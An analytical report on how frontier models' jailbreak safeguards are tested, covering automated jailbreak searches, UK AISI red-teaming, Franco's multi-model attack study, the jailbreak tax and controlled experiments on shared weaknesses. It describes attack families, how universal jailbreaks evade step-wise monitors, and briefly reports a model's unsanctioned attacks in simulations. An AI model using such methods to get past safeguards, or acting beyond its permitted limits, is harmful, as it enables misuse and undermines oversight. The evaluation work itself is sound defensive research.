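OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a much larger testing effort. The release consisted of three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, and OpenAI added probes to the first two, which are more capable. When a probe detects signs of harmful content, the system pauses the reply while a separate check determines whether to block it. The probes were new, so no test of GPT-5.5 could have covered them.

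OpenAI used more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. A single A100, an older Nvidia chip, would need about 80 years to do that much computation. The search methods included optimising a prompt step by step and training an attacker through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for success.

OpenAI tried the best jailbreak from this search on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks that can take hundreds of tool calls each. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak hardly affected its abilities. With blocking switched on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0%. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the model solved none of the tasks with the same jailbreak.

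The 10% figure may understate the original attack's strength. Suppose a task takes 200 tool calls and the safeguards check each one independently. An attack that gets past each check 99% of the time would almost always succeed on a single request, but it would finish only 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, of the tasks that the model could otherwise solve.

People also attacked GPT-5.6 directly. Four private red-teaming organisations tested it for more than a month from 3 June, and the institute carried out several rounds of its own. Unlike ordinary attackers, both groups could see the safety reasoner's written reasoning and the classifiers' decisions during testing.

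| Attacker | What it found | Position at launch, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Automated search | A universal jailbreak that solved 10% of CyberGym tasks | The same attack solved none |
| Four private organisations | An unstated number of weaknesses | All fixed |
| UK AI Security Institute | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round | OpenAI had worked to block them, and the institute expected to find similar ones |

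The institute's results are the most worrying. Its experts often developed a universal jailbreak within hours. Some jailbreaks got the model to carry out long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and appeared to preserve its performance on public benchmarks of offensive skill. The four private organisations had similar access, but OpenAI doesn't say how many universal jailbreaks they found, so it is unclear whether the institute was unusually skilled.

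The public account of these rounds comes mainly from OpenAI. AISI's blog listed no post on GPT-5.6's safeguards as of 25 November 2026. OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate AISI's success, so its admission that AISI found a universal jailbreak in every round is probably reliable. OpenAI's description of the fixes is harder to assess without AISI's view.

### Fixes made after the test

When testers find a jailbreak, the developer can retrain a classifier, change a threshold or rewrite the policy that a monitor applies. Each change creates a slightly different system, which the testers can attack in turn, but if they succeed, the developer changes it again. Unless the last round of testing ends without a change, the developer releases a system that the testers have never attacked.

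Developers partly address this with regression tests, which replay old attacks on the new version. These tests are necessary because a later change can undo an earlier fix. But they are a poor guide to how the model will handle new attacks, because developers have already built defenses against the old ones.

The time between discoveries would be more useful. Suppose a system's weaknesses are all equally easy to find, and experts take six hours on average to find one. If there are two weaknesses, fixing one doubles the average time to the next discovery to 12 hours. If there are 20, the average rises only to about 6.3 hours. Each round should therefore take noticeably longer than the last if the fixes are removing most of the weaknesses, while roughly constant times suggest that many remain. OpenAI says only that the institute's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 often took hours. It doesn't give the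 time for each round, so outsiders can't tell whether the fixes were slowing the experts down.

Even without the times, the run of successes can be used to estimate the chance of another. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple formula for predicting the next event in a series. If the institute had succeeded in three rounds out of three, the rule would put the chance of success in a fourth at (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 80%. The formula doesn't account for the fixes between rounds, which should lower the chance, or the experience that the attackers gain, which should raise it. The institute itself forecast that further testing would uncover similar jailbreaks.

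Changes can also introduce faults. A retrained classifier may allow requests that it used to block, and a settings error can disable a safeguard that works well in the laboratory. The problem with the version of GPT-5.5 that OpenAI sent for checking shows that even giving testers the right system can be hard.

A developer could freeze the release candidate, have a new team attack it, and decide whether to release it without further changes. The results would then apply to the exact system being released, but this approach is expensive. If the team found a serious vulnerability, the developer would have to fix it and repeat the test, or knowingly release the system unfixed. Fixing the vulnerability and skipping the second test is often safer for users, even though it leaves more uncertainty about how robust the final system is.

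A frozen test would also need a realistic pass mark. If the institute can break each version within hours, a rule that allows no universal jailbreaks would block every release. The developer could instead require the safeguards to withstand a stated number of hours of expert effort. The result would soon be out of date, because OpenAI, like Anthropic with Fable 5, planned to adjust the safeguards after launch to block fewer harmless requests.

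### Why OpenAI released GPT-5.6

OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and aims to make finding them take "considerable time and effort". It doesn't specify how many hours that means, so nobody can say whether GPT-5.6 met the standard. A model that experts can jailbreak within hours seems to fall short, but a real attacker without the institute's view of the safeguards would probably need longer.

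OpenAI's main argument is that severe harm takes many successful steps. A serious cyberattack may need dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, and an attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each one will find the work slow and expensive. This is a good reason to worry less about task-specific jailbreaks, but it applies much less to the institute's jailbreaks, which were universal and worked on long tasks.

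On a deliberately difficult set of cyber examples, the monitor caught 80.6% of high-risk activity and missed 19.4%. If its misses were independent, an attack with five harmful steps would escape detection with probability 0.194⁵, or about 0.03%. But a universal jailbreak exploits the same weakness every time. If it gets past the monitor at the first step, it will probably do so at the other four, so the whole attack's chance of escaping detection may be close to the chance for a single step.

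A better argument for the release is that the model's abilities were limited, since a jailbreak can't unlock an ability the model lacks. In OpenAI's tests, Sol and Terra could find vulnerabilities and write parts of exploits, but could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target without human help. This argument is weaker for poorly defended targets. In its threat assessment, OpenAI includes moderately skilled people who attack large numbers of such targets, and says that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 had made significant progress on the kind of work involved.

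OpenAI also expected the release to help defenders. It judged that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them in real attacks, so wide access would let people repair software before attackers became more capable. This benefit is plausible, but most of it doesn't depend on leaving the most dangerous uses open to jailbreaks. OpenAI already gave vetted defenders access to more sensitive abilities through a separate programme.

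Finally, OpenAI relied on catching attackers whom the immediate blocks missed. It reviews accounts for repeated suspicious activity and can restrict or ban them. This should make it riskier to develop a jailbreak by trial and error, since the failed attempts will set off many warnings. Account review is less useful against people who copy a finished jailbreak and succeed on the first try. OpenAI promised to reproduce and block newly reported jailbreaks quickly, which would limit how long a copied one worked.

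OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended the release after reading a longer, confidential report on the safeguards. That report may contain better evidence about the last round of fixes. The public reasons justify the release only if the model's limited abilities and the speed of OpenAI's response make up for safeguards that experts could still break.

### What automated search can replace

A developer can rerun an automated search after every fix to the system, which would be impossible with a crowd of volunteers. Automated search also keeps dangerous answers inside the company and does not require public access to an unreleased model. If a GPU-hour cost $1, the search for GPT-5.6 would have cost about $700,000, as much as 14 top prizes in OpenAI's expanded biology bounty. Unlike a bounty prize, this is a cost the developer pays even if the search finds nothing.

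A crowd mainly adds variety. An automated attacker optimizes for a goal the developer defined, often success on a particular benchmark, and it may reflect the developer's assumptions about what an attack looks like. For example, a search that rewarded only plainly offensive tasks would probably have missed the code-fixing requests that led to the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5. Human red-teamers can miss such requests too, but a large crowd includes people who use the product in ways its developers did not foresee.

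The tests of GPT-5.6 offer a rough comparison between automated search and human experts. OpenAI used 700,000 GPU-hours on automated search, and the institute still found universal jailbreaks in every round, which is evidence that the search did not make expert testing unnecessary. It doesn't establish that people are better attackers, because OpenAI does not say which fixes from the search were in place during each round. OpenAI had reported the same GPU-hour total when it released a preview version, so much of the search came before the general release, but the exact order of the search, fixes and testing rounds is unknown.

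The comparison also mixes human and automated methods. The institute has its own automated technique, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, and the private organisations combined manual and automated methods. The tests of Anthropic's two-stage classifier system come closer to a comparison with a bounty, because expert red-teamers with automated tools broke the system after bounty participants had failed to find a universal jailbreak. But those tests do not show how well the automation would have done without the experts.

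A cleaner experiment would give an automated attacker and a group of bounty participants the same frozen system and compare what each found. Researchers could then use the overlap to estimate how many weaknesses both missed. Suppose the automated attacker found 20 distinct weaknesses, the participants found 10, and 5 were the same. Using the capture-recapture method that ecologists use to count animals, the estimated total would be 20 × 10/5, or 40. Together, the attacker and participants would have found 25, leaving about 15 undiscovered. The true number could be higher, because both may miss the same obscure weaknesses. Little overlap would be a clear warning that neither search was close to complete.

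### What changed for GPT-6

OpenAI kept the same basic method for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but tested more carefully whether its fixes worked against unfamiliar attacks. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at its "Critical" level of cyber ability, which means it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This greatly weakened the argument that the model's limited abilities made jailbreaks less dangerous. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards.

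OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes three kinds of automated test on the model together with its safeguards: replaying old jailbreaks, trying systematic variations of them, and searching for new techniques. The old jailbreaks and their variations produced no successful exploits on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which models try to turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. Testing variations improves on replay because it can reveal a fix that blocks only the original wording.

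OpenAI separately tested the model without its outer safeguards, using some attackers that had played no part in its training. One such attacker produced half of the prompts in the fixed tests, and Astra refused a high share of the prompts overall. This is better evidence that the training generalises than a test with only familiar attackers. The comparison with older models is less fair, because OpenAI had generated the prompts specifically to break those models.

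The search for new techniques found more jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI added safeguards against these jailbreaks and said it was still testing the safeguards against new and adapted attacks. Fixes made after testing therefore remained a problem, and the model was now considerably more dangerous if misused.

OpenAI counts about 200,000 GPU-hours for one part of the search. That figure covers only the computation used by the model under attack, not by the attackers, so it doesn't mean that OpenAI searched less than it did for GPT-5.6. OpenAI had also developed GPT-Red, a model trained to find attacks, which OpenAI says makes better use of the same computation. Total GPU-hours are a poor measure of how thorough a search was if the attackers improve between releases.

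Four private organisations again attacked the new model, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. To qualify, a jailbreak had to unlock behaviour that the policies forbid while leaving the model able to do the work. That is a reasonable test of danger, but the result does not rule out less severe jailbreaks, and OpenAI does not say how many attacks fell short of the criteria.

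The card's section on safeguards mentions no jailbreak testing by the UK institute, which had jailbroken GPT-5.6 in every round. The institute did study Astra in other ways, and in September it published a post on unsanctioned attacks the model carried out in simulations. Without a repeat of the institute's jailbreak tests, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement from GPT-5.6 to Astra came from stronger safeguards and how much from the absence of the most successful known attackers.

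OpenAI also returned to relying on earlier work for two less capable models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which have the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 counterparts. The safeguards section for these models reports new tests of how often they refuse harmful requests, but no new round of expert attacks on the complete system. Reusing the design saves time, but the institute had expected to break the GPT-5.6 design again.

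Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying that both next-generation models had become less resistant to jailbreaks in some respects, and that the company adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. Direct testing caught a decline that anyone assuming steady progress would have missed. But the adjustment was another change made in response to a test, and its value depends on whether anyone attacked the adjusted models before release.

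OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It does not say whether jailbreaks were the reason for the delay. According to the post, OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. Each review would be a natural point to freeze the safeguards for a final attack, but OpenAI has not said that it will do this.

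## Successive model versions measured against the same attacks

Running the same attacks on successive models is the most direct way to check whether robustness carries over from one version to the next. Nicola Franco, who heads the AI security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, did this with Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The attacks succeeded about half as often on Fable 5 as on Opus 4.8, but three times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5. A newer version can therefore be less robust than the one it replaces, although changes in the test make the size of the decline uncertain here.

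### Three Claude models under automated attack

Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) starts from 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, ranging from copyright infringement to cyberattacks and child abuse. An open model with its refusals removed played the attacker. It used four families of attack:

- **Tree search:** the attacker writes several versions of a request, keeps the most promising and develops them further, for up to three rounds.
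- **Iterative refinement:** the attacker rewrites a prompt after each refusal, up to 12 times.
- **Persuasion:** the attacker reframes the request once, for example by appealing to authority, and does not react to the reply.
- **Static disguises:** fixed templates and encodings hide the request.

During each attack, a scoring model flagged replies that looked harmful. Five judge models from five companies then reviewed the flagged replies, and Franco counted a jailbreak only if at least four judges rated the reply harmful. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 faced all four attack families, but Fable 5.1 faced only tree search and persuasion.

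| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search and persuasion combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Iterative refinement (incomplete) | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not run |
| Static disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |

The combined row is the best basis for comparing all three models because each faced the same 15,652 attempts. With so many attempts, chance alone is very unlikely to explain the differences in that row. But Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 did about equally well under tree search. Fable 5.1 was jailbroken 380 more times than Opus 4.8 in total, and persuasion accounted for 362 of those.

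Most successful attacks needed only one or two rounds, and more than half of the successful tree searches on each Fable model needed only one. Franco concludes that further computation would help an attacker little. That may be true within three rounds, but the study can't show what a patient attacker would achieve over hundreds of messages.

### How the weak points moved

The combined rates hide large changes in opposite directions. The table gives the results for six of the ten categories, calculated from Franco's counts for tree search and persuasion.

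| Category | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 9.2% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Child safety | 10.8% | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| Criminal and economic harm | 8.2% | 1.7% | 13.5% |
| Ethical and social harm | 5.5% | 4.4% | 12.6% |
| Advice and psychological influence | 3.8% | 3.3% | 9.5% |
| Misinformation and politics | 3.5% | 3.8% | 7.2% |

Attack success rates varied even more between models on narrower topics. Attacks got Opus 4.8 to help develop exploits in 21.9% of attempts, but never succeeded on that topic with either Fable model. Fable 5.1 was weakest on psychological manipulation, where attacks succeeded 45.6% of the time, and white-collar crime, at 31.7%. Fable 5 had the lowest combined attack success rate, but it was the worst of the three on misinformation, at 21.7%.

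Which model looks most robust therefore depends on the mix of requests. A company worried mainly about cyberattacks would strongly prefer Fable 5.1 to Opus 4.8, while one worried about fraud would prefer Opus 4.8. Franco's overall rate weights every request equally. About a fifth of the requests belong to the category that includes medical, legal and financial advice, where a harmful answer may be serious for one person but is a different kind of danger from a working cyberweapon.

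The study also provides little evidence about the misuse that developers fear most. None of its 55 subcategories is devoted to biological weapons, and an attack counted as successful if it produced a single harmful reply. A model's score on this test, whether good or bad, doesn't show whether it has a universal jailbreak.

### Persuasion, search and empty replies

Persuasion succeeded 18 times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5, while tree search succeeded only 1.7 times as often. Against Fable 5.1, a single reframed request worked nearly as well as a full tree search.

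Part of the difference under tree search comes from how often the models replied at all. Across both kinds of attack, Opus 4.8 returned some text in 91.0% of attempts, Fable 5.1 in 76.4% and Fable 5 in only 56.1%. An empty reply can't be harmful, so Franco recalculated the rates using only attempts that produced text:

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
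| Persuasion | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

The tree-search rates are now close together, but the persuasion rates are still far apart. Franco infers that Fable 5's apparent advantage under search came largely from declining to answer, and that Fable 5.1 is worse at resisting persuasion.

That inference is useful for diagnosing a model but less so for deciding whether to release it. If a classifier blocks a harmful request and returns nothing, the safeguard has worked, and the original rates count that in its favor. Each model also answered a different selection of prompts, so the recalculated rates don't compare the models on the same attacks. If Fable 5 blocked the most obvious attacks, the ones it answered would have been unusually well disguised, which would make it look worse in the second table.

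### Does the judging rule matter?

The absolute rates depend heavily on the judges. Franco's June version, which covered only Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, used a majority vote of three judges. It reported tree search success rates of 11.5% for Opus 4.8 and 6.1% for Fable 5, which fell to 8.5% and 5.0% when a five-judge panel reviewed the same attacks. One of the original three judges had accepted nearly every flagged reply, so in practice an attack needed only one more vote to count as successful.

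The new panel's judges also differed widely, with one rating 20% of flagged replies as harmful and the other four rating between 58% and 67% as harmful. Franco found that Fable 5 had the lowest rate at every possible voting threshold. The ranking of the other two models depended on the threshold, with Opus 4.8 doing worst when one or two votes were enough and Fable 5.1 doing worst when three or more were required.

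Nobody has audited the results by hand at scale. Franco examined a small sample of replies to persuasion attacks, each of which all five judges had called harmful. About a fifth of the replies began with a refusal or warning but then supplied the requested content. He argues that these are real jailbreaks, and that a reviewer who read only the opening would misjudge them.

Anthropic saw a similar pattern in its own tests of Fable 5.1. The model sometimes refused an explicit request and then gave related practical detail, often while trying to reduce harm. Anthropic's graders counted many such replies as failures even when the model discouraged the behaviour. Such a reply may deserve to fail a strict test but give a criminal little help, so the number of jailbreaks is a poor measure of harm.

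### How certain is the decline in Fable 5.1?

The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 is easier to interpret because Franco attacked both models in the same round with the same attacker. For Fable 5.1, he switched to a newer attacker because the old one was no longer the strongest available. The rise from 2.72% to 8.19% could therefore reflect a better attacker as well as a weaker target.

Franco gives three reasons to doubt that the attacker explains the whole difference. The two attackers are similar in size and come from the same model family. A stronger attacker should have raised the success rates of both kinds of attack about equally, but the rise was mostly in persuasion. The success rate of tree search on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%, and a stronger attacker should not make a model look safer.

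The argument from persuasion is weaker than it seems, because an attacker that writes better might gain much more from persuasion than from tree search, which is the pattern Franco found. Persuasion gives the attacker one chance, so the quality of its writing matters a great deal, while tree search lets it recover from a poor first attempt. The child-safety result shows that something other than the attacker's strength changed, but it doesn't show how much a stronger attacker contributed to the other results.

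Franco also changed the model that scored replies during tree search. The panel confirmed 59.9% of the successes the scorer flagged on Fable 5 and 93.8% on Fable 5.1. A scorer that wrongly declares success can end a search before the attacker finds a real jailbreak. Based on the published percentages, the scorers flagged about 656 searches on Fable 5 and 730 on Fable 5.1. The panel confirmed 393 and 685 of these, a much larger difference. The change of scorer may explain some of the rise under tree search. It doesn't affect the persuasion results, for which the scorer stayed the same.

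Franco reached all three models through a hosted gateway, a service that passes requests on to the developer's model. He says the study does not cover a full production system with its own instructions, filters and monitoring. But Fable 5's many empty replies and very low rate on cyber requests suggest that at least some of its classifiers were active. Technical faults could also cause empty replies, and the published results don't separate these from replies blocked by classifiers.

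The gateway could also have made some replies from Opus 4.8, an older model, look like Fable 5's, because requests that Fable 5's safeguards block can fall back to Opus 4.8. This probably didn't happen often for cyber requests. Attacks on that topic succeeded about 30 times as often against Opus 4.8, so frequent fallbacks would have raised the success rate recorded for Fable 5.

The first version of the study dates from June 2026, when the public could use Fable 5 for only three days, so its results probably reflect the unusually strict safeguards at launch, which Anthropic later loosened. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports that the new cyber safeguards produced 60% fewer false alarms. The looser safeguards may have contributed to the higher share of answered prompts, but the change in cyber safeguards is unlikely to explain the results on fraud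 or manipulation, which those safeguards were not built to block.

The best independent support for a real decline comes from Anthropic, which sent plain harmful requests in seven languages to both models, without the extra safeguards or any standing instructions. The share of replies that facilitated harm rose from about 3.1% for Fable 5 to 5.3% for Fable 5.1. Reviewers also found the new model somewhat more receptive to framings that could make a harmful request seem legitimate, such as presenting it as an academic exercise. This kind of framing is close to what Franco calls persuasion.

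The decline seems to matter less in Anthropic's own chat product. In the same tests, both models responded harmlessly about 99.5% of the time when given the product's standing instructions. The tests used plain requests, so the instructions might help less against a deliberate attack. A company that builds on the bare model has to supply its own instructions, and it cannot assume that upgrading from Fable 5 preserves the old level of resistance.

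Anthropic's tests don't confirm the improvement in child safety. Fable 5.1 handled 84% of long conversations on this topic appropriately, compared with 88% for Fable 5, a difference within the margin of error. For cyberattacks, the two models were similarly robust against Anthropic's automated attacker, and both also had low rates in Franco's study.

The evidence makes it likely that Fable 5.1 is easier to persuade than Fable 5 in areas without dedicated classifiers, but the 18-fold increase is much less certain. Franco defends the direction of the change but not its size. He says attacking Fable 5 again with the newer attacker would settle the question, but he has not done so.

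### Old jailbreaks on new models

The bounty programme 0DIN tests each new model against its catalogue of known jailbreaks to track progress. Hall reports that 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The fall from 91 to 11 looks much larger than the improvement in Franco's study, but the withdrawal of Fable 5 interrupted the test.

The 11 successes against Fable 5 are hard to interpret because Hall doesn't say how many of the known jailbreaks 0DIN had tried by then. If the testers had tried only an eighth of the catalogue, a model as vulnerable as Opus 4.8 would have had about as many failures. If they had nearly finished, Fable 5 was far more resistant to these jailbreaks than Opus 4.8.

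Even a complete run would tend to exaggerate progress, because a catalogue contains jailbreaks that worked on some earlier model. Suppose that each model is vulnerable to its own random 10% of all possible techniques. A tester collects 1,000 techniques that work on model A and tries them on model B. Only about 100 will work, so B seems ten times as robust, but an attacker who starts afresh on B will succeed as often as on A. Real models share many weaknesses, so the effect is smaller, but it always makes the newer model look better.

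Developers also build defences against known jailbreaks, and a fixed catalogue can't adapt to those defences as a live attacker can. In Franco's tests, static disguises succeeded 80 times against Opus 4.8 and 17 times against Fable 5, out of 46,956 attempts on each model. Successful tree searches, which do adapt, fell only from 667 to 393. A tester who used only the disguises would have concluded that both models were almost impossible to jailbreak and that Fable 5 was several times better.

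Successful persuasion attacks fell from 235 on Opus 4.8 to 33 on Fable 5, an even sharper drop than for the disguises, and then rose to 597 on Fable 5.1. Old, simple attacks can become effective again, so developers have good reason to keep rerunning the catalogue. Although a poor result is a clear warning, a good one mainly shows that the model resists what attackers have already tried.

### How long experts need

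Having experts look for new jailbreaks on each model avoids the problem of a fixed catalogue. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds that the later one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak. Davies's figures of ten minutes and more than seven hours come from this comparison, which concerns biological misuse, where developers have invested heavily.

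A British government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes the change as an improvement "between model generations". But Davies did not name the two models in his talk, so his audience could not tell whether one succeeded the other. The difference may partly reflect two companies' priorities. It also partly reflects the fact that the attackers already had a working public technique for the earlier model.

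Results from 2026 show no further increase of that size in the time needed to break safeguards. The institute's experts needed six hours to break GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in April, and often only hours to break those of GPT-5.6 in July. These times are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because cyberattacks are a different domain and the attackers had improved. Davies says that whenever defenders make progress, his team develops more sophisticated attacks. If the time stays steady, safeguards and attackers could therefore be improving at about the same rate.

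The number of hours worked also doesn't account for the tools experts use. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the team using its own algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts to a model that had refused a request. Someone without that algorithm would need much longer than the recorded time.

### Effort matters more than ability

Davies says he has not seen evidence that progress has come mainly from more intelligent models recognising harmful requests and refusing them, as people once hoped. In a competition that his institute ran with Gray Swan, more capable models were slightly harder to break, but scores on a science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. He calls the benchmark a flawed measure of ability, so the true relationship could be somewhat stronger.

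Robustness also differs between companies. Davies's team could break some developers' latest models in about 30 minutes, while others took about five hours. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute attributes such gaps mostly to the effort and resources that companies put into their defences. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two models that did badly in FAR.AI's test, each cost under $300 to break, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

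This evidence doesn't come from a controlled experiment, and companies that spend more on safeguards may differ in other ways, but it helps make sense of Franco's results. Anthropic built special safeguards against cyberattacks for Fable 5, and the attack success rate in that area dropped from 9.2% to 0.3% and stayed low in the next version. In several areas without such safeguards, Fable 5.1 did worse than both its predecessors. If robustness comes mainly from targeted work, a developer has to repeat or preserve that work for every release and can't count on a more capable model to make up for a gap.

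### What a jailbroken model can still do

Two models with the same attack success rate can pose different levels of danger, even for the same harmful request. Many jailbreaks make a model less capable, for example because it has to decode a disguised question before answering, and researchers call this loss the "jailbreak tax". *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) measured it on Claude models ranging from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6.

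The team, all from Anthropic, applied 28 jailbreaks to harmless questions from five biology and science benchmarks. Most of the jailbreaks came from bounty participants and professional red-teamers. The team tried ten ways of asking for each answer and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. It then calculated the loss as

(accuracy without the jailbreak − accuracy with it) / accuracy without the jailbreak.

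Jailbreaks lowered Haiku 4.5's accuracy by 33.1% on average, but Opus 4.6's by only 7.7% when it could reason for as long as possible. Much of the difference came from jailbreaks that use ciphers, because Haiku 4.5, the weaker model, often failed to decode the question.

A stronger model is therefore more useful to an attacker for two reasons: it knows more to begin with, and it loses less when jailbroken. Suppose the same jailbreak gets past the safeguards of two models in one attempt out of ten. Without safeguards, the weaker model answers 60% of the attacker's questions correctly and the stronger one 85%. Using the losses for Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the attacker gets a correct answer in

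0.10 × 0.60 × (1 − 0.331) ≈ 4.0%

of attempts on the weaker model, and in

0.10 × 0.85 × (1 − 0.077) ≈ 7.8%

on the stronger one. The developer would have to halve the jailbreak's success rate just to keep the attacker's results the same. That is roughly the improvement Franco measured between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, although nobody has measured the loss of ability for those two models.

Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the UK institute's automated technique, was one of the most effective attacks, and it also reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 by only about 2%. It got past Anthropic's biological classifier on 92% to 100% of a small set of harmful prompts, depending on the model. Prompts that were better at evading the classifier did no more damage to the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model less capable when they argue that it is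 safe to release.

The performance loss from jailbreaks may still provide some protection on long tasks. The average loss across models was 21.8% on the benchmark that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that needed the least. In a preliminary test on a task with many steps, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by 40% on average. Small errors could accumulate over such a task, though the team did not test this explanation.

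The results also may not apply to the attacks in Franco's study, because Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates, while Franco's attacker rewrote each request. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research on older models that found losses of more than 90% for some attacks that rewrite requests. Franco's judges decided whether a reply was harmful but did not check whether its instructions would work, so some of the 1,282 jailbreaks of Fable 5.1, and some of those of the older models, may have produced bad advice. Testing both the success rate and the quality of the answers on each new version would show whether a decline in robustness had also made the model more useful to attackers.

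## Controlled experiments on whether two models share the same jailbreaks

A new version of a commercial model usually differs from the old one in several ways, so comparisons like Franco's can't show which change made it more or less robust. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing 150 small models that differed only in known ways. Repeating a model's post-training with the examples in a different order left its weaknesses almost unchanged. Repeating the pretraining run on the same data changed them noticeably, and switching to different safety data changed them more.

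### How the experiment worked

Training involves random choices, such as the model's starting values and the order of the training text, which are fixed by a number called a seed. Chang and colleagues started from DataDecide, a public collection of base models with three pretraining runs for each of 25 mixtures of training text, each run using a different seed. The base models have 1 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is tiny by commercial standards. The team post-trained each of the 75 base models twice on the same data, which included examples of refusing harmful requests, and changed only the order of the examples.

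The team then sent every model 3,212 prompts, each a harmful request wrapped in a jailbreak, and collected 20 responses per prompt. Another model, WildGuard, judged whether each response was a refusal. A prompt's non-refusal rate is the share of coherent responses that were not refusals. For example, if all 20 responses are coherent and 15 are refusals, the rate is 25%.

To compare two models, the team calculated the correlation between their two lists of rates. A correlation of 1 means that the rates rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Twenty responses give only a rough estimate of each rate, so even two identical models would score below 1. The team corrected for this noise by dividing the measured correlation r by the models' reliabilities:

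r / √(ρ₁ρ₂).

A model's reliability ρ reflects how well the rates from one half of its responses match those from the other half. In one group of 12 models, the reliabilities were about 0.945, so correcting for them raised a measured correlation of 0.930 to 0.984.

### How often a model breaks and which prompts break it

This correlation measures whether the same prompts tend to break two models, regardless of how often each one breaks overall. Suppose three prompts break an old model 20%, 40% and 60% of the time, and a new model 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. The correlation is exactly 1, although the new model breaks half as often. In another case, the old and new models might each break on a tenth of all prompts, with no overlap. A benchmark with one score per model would rate them as equally robust, but fixes for the old model's jailbreaks would do little for the new one.

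In the experiment, pretraining data mattered much more for how often jailbreak prompts worked on a model than for which ones worked. It accounted for about 49% of the variation in models' average non-refusal rates, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the order of post-training. These shares are very uncertain. The 95% interval for the data's share is 12% to 70%, and the pretraining run had the largest share when a different judge model was used.

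Chance differences between runs can therefore make comparisons of average scores misleading. When the team compared two data mixtures using one model from each, the result contradicted the six-model averages 23.4% of the time. Estimating a mixture's average to within a standard error of 2 percentage points took three base models, and reaching 1 point would take about 12. A company is unlikely to pretrain a frontier model 12 times to measure how much its score varies by chance.

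### What survives a new pretraining run

The models in the table all had the same post-training data. A reliable jailbreak is a prompt that works at least nine times out of ten. The last column covers the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model. It shows their success rate on the other model divided by their success rate on the first.

| Difference between the models | Correlation | Reliable jailbreaks that stay reliable | Effect kept by the best tenth of prompts |
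|---|---|---|---|
| Order of post-training | 0.984 | 75.0% | 99.4% |
| Pretraining run, on the same data | 0.811 | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Pretraining run and data | 0.779 | 58.7% | 91.9% |

The correlations were in this order for all 25 data mixtures. A new run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and new data lowered it by another 0.032. Chang and colleagues had predicted that the data would matter at least as much as the run.

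Even so, models from different runs shared most of their weaknesses. The correlation of 0.811 means that one model's success rates account for about two-thirds of the variation in the other's. The 322 most effective prompts on one run would lose only about 7% of their effect on another. The published figures imply that about 22% of all prompts were reliable jailbreaks of a typical model, so the 61% carry-over is nearly three times what chance would produce. Complete reversals were very rare. On average, only about seven of the 3,212 prompts worked at least 90% of the time on one run and at most 10% on another run with the same data.

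Part of this agreement exists because some jailbreaks are strong, and some requests are hard to refuse, on almost any model. To remove these effects, the team took 1,212 prompts, each combining a harmful request with one of 91 attack templates, and subtracted the average effect of each template and each request. The remainders, which show how well particular combinations worked, had a correlation of 0.946 between models that differed only in the order of post-training, but 0.421 between models from different pretraining runs. A new pretraining run therefore kept much of the general pattern of which templates and requests succeeded, but changed many of the particular combinations that worked.

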